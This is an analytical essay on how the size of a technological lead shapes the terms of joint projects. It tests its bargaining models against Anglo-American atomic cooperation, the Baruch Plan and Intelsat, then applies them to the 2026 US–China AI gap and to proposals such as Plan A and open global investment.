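History gives a rough check on the models, which predict that a state confident of winning will resist equal terms, that a state falling behind will have to accept worse ones, and that a state which moves its experts into a partner's programme may later regret it. All three happened between Britain and the United States over the atomic bomb from 1941 to 1958. Two other cases are the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American offer to share control of atomic energy with a rival, and Intelsat, a satellite venture founded in 1964 that the United States ran with its allies.

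### Britain turns down a merger, 1941–1942

In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms, not tons, of U-235, a rare form of uranium (Lee, 2022, *Crucial?*). A British committee code-named MAUD followed this up and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. American work was slower, and according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt's chief science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, at first wondered whether to continue it.

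The British findings changed their minds. Bush briefed Roosevelt on them on 9 October 1941, and two days later Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill agreed in December to exchange views (International Churchill Society, 2013), but his government did not want a merger. Brown argues that this was because the British thought they were ahead in the science and imperial habits blinded them to the economics. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had also warned Churchill that summer against relying on the Americans to build the plant, saying that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

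Britain overestimated how well it could do without a deal. It was ahead in physics, but a bomb also required enormous factories, and Britain was short of steel and skilled workers. An honest forecast in 1941 would have accounted for American industry and shown that Britain's bargaining position was likely to get worse. Waiting gains nothing on average only when the forecast already includes such factors.

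By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, was warning Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset" and that it should merge its programme with the American one while it still had something to contribute. A year after the MAUD report, Britain could not build even a pilot plant for separating uranium. Anderson sent the Americans written proposals in August, but the US Army was taking over their project, and they put off answering. *The British Mission* (Fakley 1983), which draws on the official British history, says that the Americans probably no longer expected Britain to be of much use.

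### The Americans restrict the exchange

In December 1942 the committee in charge of the American atomic bomb project assessed Britain's value to the project. Its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which the National Security Archive has published, considered three options: end all exchange, share everything, or share only what the recipient could use during the war.

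The committee found that a complete break would do little damage. British research on one method of separating uranium was helpful but not vital. Canada might hold back heavy water, but its plant would make only half a ton a month, while the Americans planned to make two to five tons. Canada might also withhold uranium ore, which was more worrying because the Americans did not yet know how much they had at home. A break would also make secrets easier to keep. The committee recommended the third option, and Roosevelt accepted it.

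This is close to the calculation in the worked example. Two allies working separately are not racing each other, so the race risk is about the same as the project risk, and they can gain only by combining their inputs. With a joining cost of 0.04 and a project risk of 0.05, the weaker partner has to raise the value of the project by about 4.2% before sharing is worthwhile. The American committee thought that Britain's contribution was worth less than the secrecy lost by sharing.

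The third option was also less generous than it sounds, because Britain had no plans to build large plants during the war and so had no wartime use for most of what the Americans knew. Conant had made the same argument to Bush the day before the report. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, adds that both men suspected the British of wanting the knowledge for scientific and commercial prestige after the war.

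In February 1943, Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, that the Americans were asking to be told about British experiments while "refusing altogether any information about theirs" (Churchill, 1943, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*). The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* from that spring shows that he wrote again on 27 February and 20 March, and that Hopkins twice promised an answer was on its way. Meanwhile, the British studied whether they could build a bomb alone and concluded that they could not do it in time to affect the war in Europe.

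### The Quebec Agreement and what it was worth

Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), its main terms were these:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what industrial and commercial benefits Britain received after the war.
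- A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work.
- The two countries would exchange research freely, but information about large plants only by special arrangement.

Some of this fits the bargaining model well. Britain was far behind, and it gave up its claim to commercial benefits, which was what Bush and Conant suspected it of wanting. But the model does not explain why Britain got a veto over the use of the bomb. By then the Americans expected their project to cost more than a billion dollars, while Britain spent about half a million pounds on its own project in 1943. Wellerstein attributes the veto to Churchill persuading Roosevelt in person. The two countries were also fighting a war together, and Roosevelt had reasons unrelated to the bomb to keep Churchill content. The atomic agreement is better understood as one part of a larger bargain, in which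 Britain had much more to offer.

The terms were worth less in practice than on paper. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, used the clause on special arrangements to withhold information about plants, as his biographer Robert Norris points out in a comment on Wellerstein's article. The veto did little to constrain the Americans either. Hymans, in *Britain and Hiroshima*, describes the process of obtaining British consent in 1945 as uneventful. On 30 April Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, the British military representative on the joint committee, told London that the Americans would soon need its view. Churchill and Anderson briefly discussed the proper form, and Churchill approved on 1 July.

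Historians and participants disagree about how much the British contributed. The official history of the American project called their technical and engineering contribution "practically nil". Groves acknowledged that their help was substantial but thought the Americans could have managed without it. Wellerstein credits the 19 British scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, with major contributions. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was passing the designs to the Soviet Union, so the secrecy argument against sharing also proved correct.

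### After the war

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes, until both decided to end it. Brown says that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the agreement. In November 1945 Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation".

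The three governments soon disagreed about what that meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, summarises the argument between Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee. Attlee said that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to information for its own plants. Truman replied that he had promised to share basic science, not plant designs, and would not have signed if told otherwise. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to pass restricted atomic data to any foreign country, including Britain.

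This is a clear case of a commitment problem. Britain had moved its scientists into the American programme and closed its own, and once the Americans had the bomb they no longer needed Britain to stay. Cherwell's fear in 1941 was reasonable, but because Britain refused the merger then, it joined later with less to bargain with. Better terms in 1941 probably would not have survived, because Congress wrote the McMahon Act and most of its members did not know what Roosevelt had promised.

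Britain did have uranium. Under a July 1946 arrangement, Britain and the United States each took half of the new ore, most of which came from the Belgian Congo. British stocks grew far beyond what Britain could use, while the American programme ran short. The Americans reopened talks in November 1947, and on 7 January 1948 the two countries and Canada agreed on new terms. Britain gave up its veto under the Quebec Agreement, and the United States got most of the ore. In return, Britain received information in nine areas, though Arneson acknowledges that the Americans were more restrictive than the British would have liked.

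So a state years behind in knowledge could still get something from the leader if it controlled an input the leader lacked. But Britain got only a little for the ore. Brown observes that the Americans had got what they wanted from the 1948 agreement, so they had little reason to respond when Britain pressed for complete collaboration a year later. The arrest of Fuchs in February 1950 ended whatever chance remained.

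### Britain catches up

In October 1946 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told colleagues that Britain needed its own atomic bomb "whatever it costs", after an American secretary of state had talked down to him on the telephone. A small group of ministers approved the work in January 1947. Britain tested its first bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952, but the test did not restore cooperation with the United States. Less than a month later, the United States exploded a thermonuclear device, the forerunner of the hydrogen bomb, which put Britain behind again.

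Americans changed their minds after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, and they suddenly had to worry about Soviet missiles. Three weeks later President Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, announced that their countries would work together on defence research. Britain had been testing designs for a hydrogen bomb since May, and exploded its first fully successful one on 8 November. In July 1958 Congress amended the law, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which still governs their exchange of nuclear weapon designs.

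The amendment allowed the United States to share design information only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, which in effect made the size of the gap a legal condition for sharing. Telling a state what it already mostly knows gives away few secrets, so the joining cost falls as the laggard catches up. Fakley reports that when scientists from the two countries compared their work, they found they had developed remarkably similar weapons during eleven years of working separately.

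The table shows the gap, the odds and the terms at each stage. Nobody calculated the odds at the time, so that column is a judgement.

| Date | Gap | Odds without cooperation | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | Britain ahead in science, the United States far stronger in industry | Open, though Britain thought it was winning | Roosevelt offers joint work; Britain prefers to exchange information |
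| July–August 1942 | American programme growing fast, British one stalled | The United States likely to finish before Britain | Britain asks for fuller cooperation; the Americans delay |
| Early 1943 | Britain has no large plants | Britain very unlikely to finish during the war | The Americans share only what Britain can use in wartime |
| August 1943 | As before, and wider | As before | Quebec: joint work, a British veto on use, commercial terms left to the president |
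| August 1946 | The United States has bombs, Britain has none | Britain can build one alone within some years | The McMahon Act ends most sharing |
| January 1948 | British weapons programme a year old | As before | Britain gives up the veto and much of the ore for limited information |
| October 1952 | Britain has an atomic bomb, the United States about to test a thermonuclear device | Britain has succeeded alone | No real change |
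| July 1958 | Both have hydrogen bombs | Both have succeeded | Exchange of weapon designs |

Part of this sequence fits the idea that the terms depend on the size of the gap. Britain was offered the most when it was ahead, had to ask when it fell behind, and regained full exchange when it had nearly caught up. But each step has other explanations, some of them better.

Wartime need explains the Quebec Agreement at least as well as Britain's bargaining position does, and the end of that need explains much of the change in 1946. Secrecy explains the restrictions of 1943 and helps explain the McMahon Act, because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was working on the bill. Commercial rivalry played a part in 1943 but had little to do with the 1958 agreement. That agreement probably owes more to Sputnik than to the British hydrogen bomb, because the two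 leaders announced their cooperation two weeks before the bomb's first fully successful test. The Soviet Union gave the Americans a reason to share, and the closing of the gap perhaps led them to choose Britain as their partner.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to the plants that produced the explosive. The authority would inspect every country and license harmless uses. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No state would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

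Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then agree on controls. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in June 1948.

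Both plans would have ended with no national bombs, so the dispute was largely about who would give something up first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its bomb work and let inspectors survey its uranium while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans had then changed their minds, the Soviet Union would have lost time and revealed the location of its mines. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Neither government could be sure the other would complete the later steps.

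Even if everyone had kept the agreement, the United States would still have known how to build a bomb and the Soviet Union would not have tested one. If it had broken down ten years later, the Americans would have started well ahead. This resembles the pause that Roussel and colleagues model, in which the laggard has more reason than the leader to break away because the deal keeps the laggard behind.

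The two governments also seem to have had different ideas of the gap. The American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb varied widely:

| Date of estimate | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | A technically capable country could catch up in three or four years |
| 1945 | Groves | Up to twenty years |
| October 1946 | Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA | Between 1950 and 1953 |
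| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The British were no better informed. A December 1945 estimate, described in The National Archives' *‘Only a bold course can save civilisation’*, put Soviet output at 50 bombs a year by 1953 but gave no date for the first. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant had therefore been about right five years earlier, and the intelligence agencies had overestimated the remaining lead for most of the time since.

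An American official in mid-1946 who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 would have thought the lead was seven years. It was actually three. Stalin knew more, because he had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 and his spies had supplied a description of the American design. A government that expects its rival to need seven years can reasonably ask that rival to go first, but a rival that expects to need only three or four has less reason to agree. This would be a case of conflicting optimism, although Stalin's optimism was justified.

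A simpler explanation is that Stalin would have refused whatever the size of the American lead. His government did not admit foreign inspectors to anything important, did not want an authority with a Western majority to own its mines and power plants, and distrusted capitalist states as a matter of doctrine. On the American side, Brown describes opinions ranging from those who wanted to keep the monopoly whatever the consequences to those who thought that there was no real secret to keep and that only international control would bring security. Some historians suspect that Baruch added the clause on the veto knowing that Moscow would reject it. If either government never intended to agree, the size of the lead made little difference.

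In this episode, the leader offered to give up its entire lead, but this was not enough because it would do so only as the last step. Later negotiators aimed for less, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the existing nuclear states with their weapons.

### Intelsat

In satellite communications, the leader did share, and it kept sharing as its own stake fell. In the early 1960s the United States was the only Western country that could build a communications satellite and put it into a high orbit. Congress created a private company, Comsat, to run the American part of a global system. On 20 August 1964 the first members signed interim agreements to own the satellites together, in the organisation that became Intelsat.

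The founders based shares on forecasts of each country's international telephone traffic. Comsat got 61%, the Western European countries together got 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together got 8.5%. New members would dilute everyone's share, but the agreement capped their combined stake at 17%, so Comsat's share could never fall below about 50.6% (0.83 × 61%). Comsat also managed the system.

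Each member's votes were proportional to its share. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members. The Europeans could therefore block a decision if they all voted together, because Comsat, Canada, Japan and Australia had only 69.5% of the votes and needed 73.5%. On some matters, however, the requirement dropped from 12.5 points to 8.5 after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 points, so with their support Comsat could then go ahead without any European votes.

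These terms reflected the United States' strong lead, and the other members accepted them partly because they were temporary. The 1964 agreements required the members to negotiate a permanent arrangement, and a conference to negotiate it opened in Washington in February 1969. The United States resisted some of the changes, but the members finished the permanent agreements in 1971. These came into force on 12 February 1973.

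| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Permanent agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of shares | Forecast traffic | Actual use of the system, adjusted regularly |
| American share | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | About 40% at first, and around a quarter by the mid-1980s |
| Limit on one member's votes | None | 40% |
| Can the United States block a decision alone? | Yes | No, it needs at least three other board members |
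| Manager | Comsat | An international staff, with Comsat as a contractor for the first six years |

After the last change in voting, the board could pass a measure with two thirds of the votes, which Comsat could block with 40%. It could also pass one with the support of all but three board members, whatever their shares. So a large member could not block a measure unless several others also opposed it.

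By 1969 other countries had caught up in some respects. Several had built their own ground stations, more of the world's calls went through the system without passing through the United States, and France and West Germany had agreed in 1967 to build a satellite, Symphonie. That project gave them experience and a more credible alternative before the conference. As the earlier discussion of scheduled reviews suggested, a date for renegotiation gives members a reason to strengthen their position beforehand, though both governments also wanted a space industry for its own sake.

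The United States still had a wide lead in launching satellites. No other Western country could put a commercial satellite into the necessary orbit, and the United States would launch Symphonie only if it did not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments then paid for their own launcher, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. The American attempt to protect the joint venture probably helped create a competitor to American rockets.

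Commercial interest explains much of Intelsat without reference to the gap. A satellite link across the Atlantic is useless without a station on the far side, so Comsat still needed foreign telephone authorities as customers and partners as the American lead grew. The American share later fell mainly because shares followed use, and use spread as about eighty countries joined. Little of the fall reflected a loss of technical superiority. The United States also had a political motive, since it wanted a global system under Western leadership before the Soviet Union could offer one. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

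Members also risked little by joining. A state that sold its share in Intelsat lost some income and some influence over the price of telephone calls, but its security didn't suffer, and nobody expected the owner of the best satellite to dominate the rest. This is probably why the United States could accept a smaller stake every few years. Several current plans for an international AI project borrow Intelsat's weighted votes, but they would have to apply them to a technology that the leader values much more.

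### How far three cases go

None of these cases is a successful joint project between rivals. Britain and the United States were allies, and the members of Intelsat were allies or customers. The only offer between rivals failed, and when the Soviet Union had the choice in satellites, it built a separate system. The cases are therefore consistent with the view that rivals will never share a decisive technology on any terms.

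Other things also changed whenever the gap did. Between the spring of 1945 and the summer of 1946, the United States acquired a working bomb, but the war also ended, both countries changed leaders, a spy ring came to light and Congress took over atomic policy. Any of these could explain the American decision to stop sharing. Three cases are too few to separate so many causes, and these three are famous, so they may differ from the less well-known occasions when one government proposed a merger and another ignored it.

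The terms seem to have depended about as much on what the leader needed from its partners as on the size of its lead. In 1948 the Americans had almost no use for British knowledge, but they gave Britain a little information in return for Congo uranium. The United States stayed in Intelsat while its share shrank because it needed foreign ground stations. In AI the nearest equivalents would be chips, electricity or data that the leader could not get elsewhere. A laggard without any of these would be in something like Britain's position in early 1943, except that it would be asking a rival, not an ally, to share.

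The atomic bomb was also less decisive than people in the 1940s feared. Cherwell wrote in 1941 that whoever had a uranium plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. The United States had a monopoly of the bomb for four years but did not manage to dictate terms to Moscow. The Soviet Union and Britain both survived being beaten to the bomb, and Britain built its own seven years after Hiroshima. If the first decisive AI system gave its owner a similar, temporary advantage, the worked example would exaggerate how much the odds of winning matter, because it assumes that the winner takes everything.

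## The gap in 2026 and the terms on offer

American officials overestimated their lead over the Soviet Union for most of the 1940s, partly because they could only guess what Soviet laboratories were doing. China's lag in AI is easier to judge, because Chinese companies release models that anyone can test. Estimates for 2026 still range from about four to eight months, and outsiders can't test either side's unreleased models.

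### How far behind China is

A lag in months usually means how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current results on some set of tests. In May 2025 Recorded Future, a security company, estimated the lag at about three to six months. A year later Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open models (those whose files anyone can download) about four months behind closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The US Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 only that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind.

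It is tempting to read these figures as a slowly widening gap, but each comes from different tests and different models.

Epoch's comparison of open and closed models is only a proxy for the gap between the two countries. It works because the leading Chinese companies publish many of their best models, while the leading American ones mostly don't. But the gap is larger than Epoch's figure if the best open model is American, and smaller if a Chinese company has a closed model that beats every open one.

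Unreleased systems are a second source of error, and they could make the measured gap either too large or too small. When an American company holds back a model for safety reasons, the measured gap shrinks but the company's internal lead stays the same. Because both sides hold back some systems, a measured gap of four to eight months could mean a real gap of perhaps two to twelve.

### Computing power

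The gap in computing power is much wider. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

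Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a ratio of five to one means Chinese research would run at about 45% of the American speed. At that speed China should be falling further behind every year, but the published estimates don't clearly show that. Chinese companies may be using their chips more efficiently, or learning a lot from American work.

Anthropic, an American AI developer, attributes Chinese labs' closeness to their talent, their skill at getting round export controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Copying of this kind can bring a state close to the leader but not past it. Anthropic competes with these labs and praises the controls, so it is not a neutral source. If Anthropic is right, though, the gap between released models understates the American lead.

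Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China spends about ten years catching up in chip production while trying to hold the gap in models to one or two years. On the published tests, the gap is already shorter than that, so China may be doing better than it had counted on.

### What a few months are worth

Gan's rule gives a leader eight months ahead a 65% chance of winning and a leader four months ahead a 58% chance. The rule treats the value of a month's lead as fixed, but the same lead is worth more when the race will end soon, and how soon it ends depends on how quickly AI speeds up AI research.

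The table assumes that the leader would finish first by exactly the length of its lead if nothing unexpected happened, and that luck then shifts the difference between the two finishing dates. If decisive AI is many years away, luck has time to shift that difference by a year or two. If AI does most of the research and the remaining work takes eighteen months, a setback might delay a project by only weeks. In the table, the shifts follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is the typical shift. The figures are illustrative.

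| Typical shift from luck | Leader's odds with a 4-month lead | Leader's odds with an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 57% | 63% |
| 12 months | 63% | 75% |
| 6 months | 75% | 91% |

Faster research also turns a lead of the same number of months into a larger lead in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses an 18-month scenario in which the last three months cover half of the range of capability. If two states follow this path four months apart, the leader is ahead by 6% of the range when the laggard starts and by 59% when the leader reaches the end. Nobody has good evidence on whether four months at the top of the range are enough to gain a lasting advantage.

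The American odds could therefore be from about 57% to about 91%. In the worked example, both sides would accept a leader's share of 50% to 62% at the low end of those odds, and 79% to 90% at the high end. These ranges don't overlap, so no single share is safe to propose without some view of how fast AI research will go. If the race also gets safer as the lead grows, at the illustrative rates used earlier, no share would be acceptable to both sides at the high end.

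Two governments could therefore fail to agree on a share even if an inspector measured the gap perfectly and both accepted that it was eight months. If Washington expects AI to speed up research sharply and Beijing doesn't, Washington may put its chance of winning at 91% and Beijing may put its own at 37%. Washington then wants at least 79% of the project, and Beijing will concede at most 67%.

### Allies

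The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments have bargaining power because the leader needs what their companies supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips themselves. Without that bargaining power, the logic of the worked example implies that the three governments should accept almost any share, because their companies are not about to build the decisive system first.

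The lead also depends on sites for computing clusters. Carnegie expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026, but calls the American lead fragile because grid capacity and permitting rules are tightening and political opposition is growing. The Gulf states are offering energy and capital to developers who can't get enough at home.

A deal between the United States and its allies differs from one with China because the race continues. The race risk stays at 0.20, so the gain has to come from better odds against China. If the American odds are 80% alone and 90% with the allies' machines, memory and sites, working alone is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the United States, and the joint effort is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the two sides split the joining cost equally, the allies need at least 2.8% of the project, and the United States would give up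 at most 8.3%.

The allies could get more if refusing hurt the United States. If they could cut the American odds to 60% by withholding supplies, going alone would be worth only 0.48 to the United States, and the allies could hold out for up to 31%.

Forethought says the supplier states could threaten to withhold chips or chip-making machines, sell them to China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or start a programme of their own, an "Airbus for AGI". It concedes that these steps are far from likely today, but argues that governments would behave very differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all power. It adds that the threats need not be very credible if the allies ask for little. That is probably right, because a government that depends on American defence would find it hard to supply America's main rival but could quite easily delay a licence.

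Commentators disagree about how much leverage countries other than the United States and China have. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that every important chip company is in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, counters that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others do have leverage and would use it to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. A single supplier may be replaceable in time, which is a reason for suppliers to bargain together. Forethought recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington.

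A better fallback would also help the weaker side bargain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build frontier models without either superpower. But the EU has 5% of the world's computing power and America has 75%, so by the square-root rule the EU would do research at about a quarter of the American speed. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also expects middle powers to struggle to make credible bids for technological sovereignty. Even a programme that could never win might be worth starting to get better terms, as Symphonie was before the Intelsat conference.

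### Four sets of terms

Forethought's international project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% together, or about 22% of the founders' combined stake. In the allied example above, Washington would accept that split only if it put its odds without them below about 67%. But founders also pay for their equity in proportion, so Washington could offer a little more than this calculation allows.

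The plan assumes a large gap. Forethought gives the United States a majority because it expects American domination without a project. It also expects pooling to lengthen the lead over everyone outside the project. It leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would refuse, and it leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later.

China would then have three choices. It could buy some of the 23% of equity set aside for later members, which other countries and companies could also buy. Even if it bought all 23%, it couldn't block a major decision alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes. It could instead stay outside but stop training frontier models, and so count as a country "in good standing". It would then get cheap access to some models, a promise that nobody would use the AI against its sovereignty, and about 0.9% of the equity.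 That is its share of the 10% reserved for such countries, half of which is divided equally and half by population. Or it could refuse both options and lose all AI-related trade with the members.

**Open global investment** could start without a treaty. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and sell shares to investors everywhere, including rival governments. He suggests capping any one country's stake at perhaps 20%. Some shares could carry 1 vote and others 10 or 1,000, with the higher-vote shares reserved for countries that accept common rules on responsible AI.

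The share classes could give a rival a much larger share of the profits than of the votes. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, a rival that owned a fifth of the company in ordinary shares would get a fifth of the profits and less than 2% of the votes. The host government would keep its export controls, and Bostrom suggests using the 1,000-vote shares to persuade other countries to adopt similar controls.

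He doesn't assume a gap of any particular size, since the present arrangement is already a rough version of the model. He says this kind of participation is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their own programmes, though it might make them less hurried, and they might give them up if the danger from racing were very high. It therefore fails as a joint project, because both states go on racing.

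A stake in the leader's project could still make the race safer. The laggard with a 5% chance of winning had reason to accept a 7% risk of ruin to save one month. If it owned a fifth of the leader's project and trusted the leader to pay, it should accept only about 1.2%. That trust is the weak point, because the host government could seize the company just when the shares became valuable.

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends rather than predicts a deal called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to supervise AI together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both governments control where new chips go, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario, reports an estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips,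 and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than ten years to become decisive.

Companies in both countries keep building AI, so the deal isn't strictly a joint project. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts. Other countries follow the rules and get access, data centres and some of the wealth, but very little voting power. If the deal breaks down, each superpower can destroy computing capacity that the other has built.

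The scenario places this bargain in 2029, when the United States has a significant lead in both capability and computing power. China agrees partly because it is losing, and Astral Codex Ten calls the result an "enforced tie". A tie would erase the leader's advantage. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, objects that slowing everyone else down while China speeds up benefits China on net. Friedman thinks the plan fails as a bargain for this reason. It attracts Beijing by giving Chinese companies time and access to American research, but Washington won't accept that, and Beijing would regard a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

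The plan also has no voting rule. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, a critique on an online forum, quotes the scenario's account of a dispute in which the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until one gives way. The critic doubts that the omission is an oversight, because any rule that suited one superpower would tend not to suit the other, and neither superpower would let third countries break a tie. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, replied that open research and the power to destroy each other's data centres would still improve on the status quo, and invited better proposals. The critic answered, persuasively, that both governments would be accepting a definite new danger, that a rival could cripple their economy, to reduce one they regard as distant and uncertain.

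OpenSeek is the proposal closest to a joint project between the United States and China. LawAI, a legal research institute, imagines both governments putting their AI investments into a single laboratory, which would build one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. Sharing the base model would end the lead as surely as Plan A does, and faster.

### Which terms both states would accept

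In the worked example, Plan A and OpenSeek effectively give each state half, at least until one of them breaks the deal. In Forethought's plan, China could buy at most 23%. For each stake, the table shows the leader's odds at which both states would prefer that stake to racing, with the project risk and joining cost unchanged. The last column shows the same odds for a much more dangerous race.

| China's stake | Both accept at a race risk of 0.20 | Both accept at a race risk of 0.50 |
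|---|---|---|
| Half (Plan A or OpenSeek) | leader's odds of 50% to 57% | 50% to 91% |
| 23%, if Washington counts only its own 52% | never | 60% to 95% |
| 23%, if Washington counts its allies' 15% as its own | 75% to 77% | 60% and above |
| About 0.9%, as a country in good standing | never | never |

At a race risk of 0.20, the two plans suit both states over almost none of the plausible range of American odds, 57% to 91%. An equal split works only at the very bottom of the range. Forethought's terms work in a band two percentage points wide, if China buys every available share and Washington doesn't mind which friendly country owns the 15%. At a race risk of 0.50, both plans suit both states over most of the range.

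Two people may agree about the gap even if one thinks Plan A is obviously in America's interest and the other thinks it is a surrender. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race at 75%. Above about 55%, even a leader certain of winning should accept an equal split. A president who put the risk at 20% should refuse one unless the two countries were nearly level.

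The 0.9% is too little at any odds because China's half of the joining cost alone would outweigh it. The calculation leaves out the promise to respect China's sovereignty, which might be worth far more to Beijing than the equity if Beijing believed it was certain to lose and the winner would keep its word. It also treats votes like money, but an American government that could decide most questions alone might value its 52% share at much more than 52% of the project's value.

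### Whether China thinks it is in this race

Both plans rely on Beijing fearing defeat. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for industry, health care, research and government. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* likewise says that AGI is less central to the thinking of China's leading developers. If so, Beijing may expect to do quite well even if it comes second.

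Suppose both governments put the American odds of winning at 65%, but Beijing thinks losing the race would still leave it with 30% of what winning is worth. Racing is then worth 0.44 to Beijing, instead of the 0.28 it would be worth if losing left it with nothing. Beijing will concede at most 52% of a joint project, while Washington needs at least 57%. Once Beijing values losing at more than about a fifth of what winning is worth, no split is acceptable to both governments.

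The critic of Plan A similarly objects that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else, and that a confident, rising power may not believe an eight-month lag in AI models threatens it with ruin. Kokotajlo granted that this would weaken China's reasons for a deal, but pointed out that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want one. His broader claim, that the side falling behind generally wants a deal more, holds only if that side notices it is falling behind and cares.

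Forethought's proposed threat to cut off AI-related trade makes more sense given this, because a government that expects to live comfortably with second place might reconsider if second place meant exclusion from that trade. But the threat could also convince Beijing that the race is for survival, and lead it to race harder.

### What governments have said

No government appears to have offered to build advanced AI jointly with its main rival. As Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* recounts, in July 2025 the White House published an action plan for American dominance in AI, and three days later China published a plan for global governance. The Chinese plan called for collaboration, but neither plan proposed a shared programme.

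*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study that reviews policy up to July 2026, describes an American policy of supporting open models, exporting complete AI systems to allies, and tightening controls on competitors' access to chips and chip-making equipment. Allies can therefore buy American AI, but buying it does not give them part ownership.

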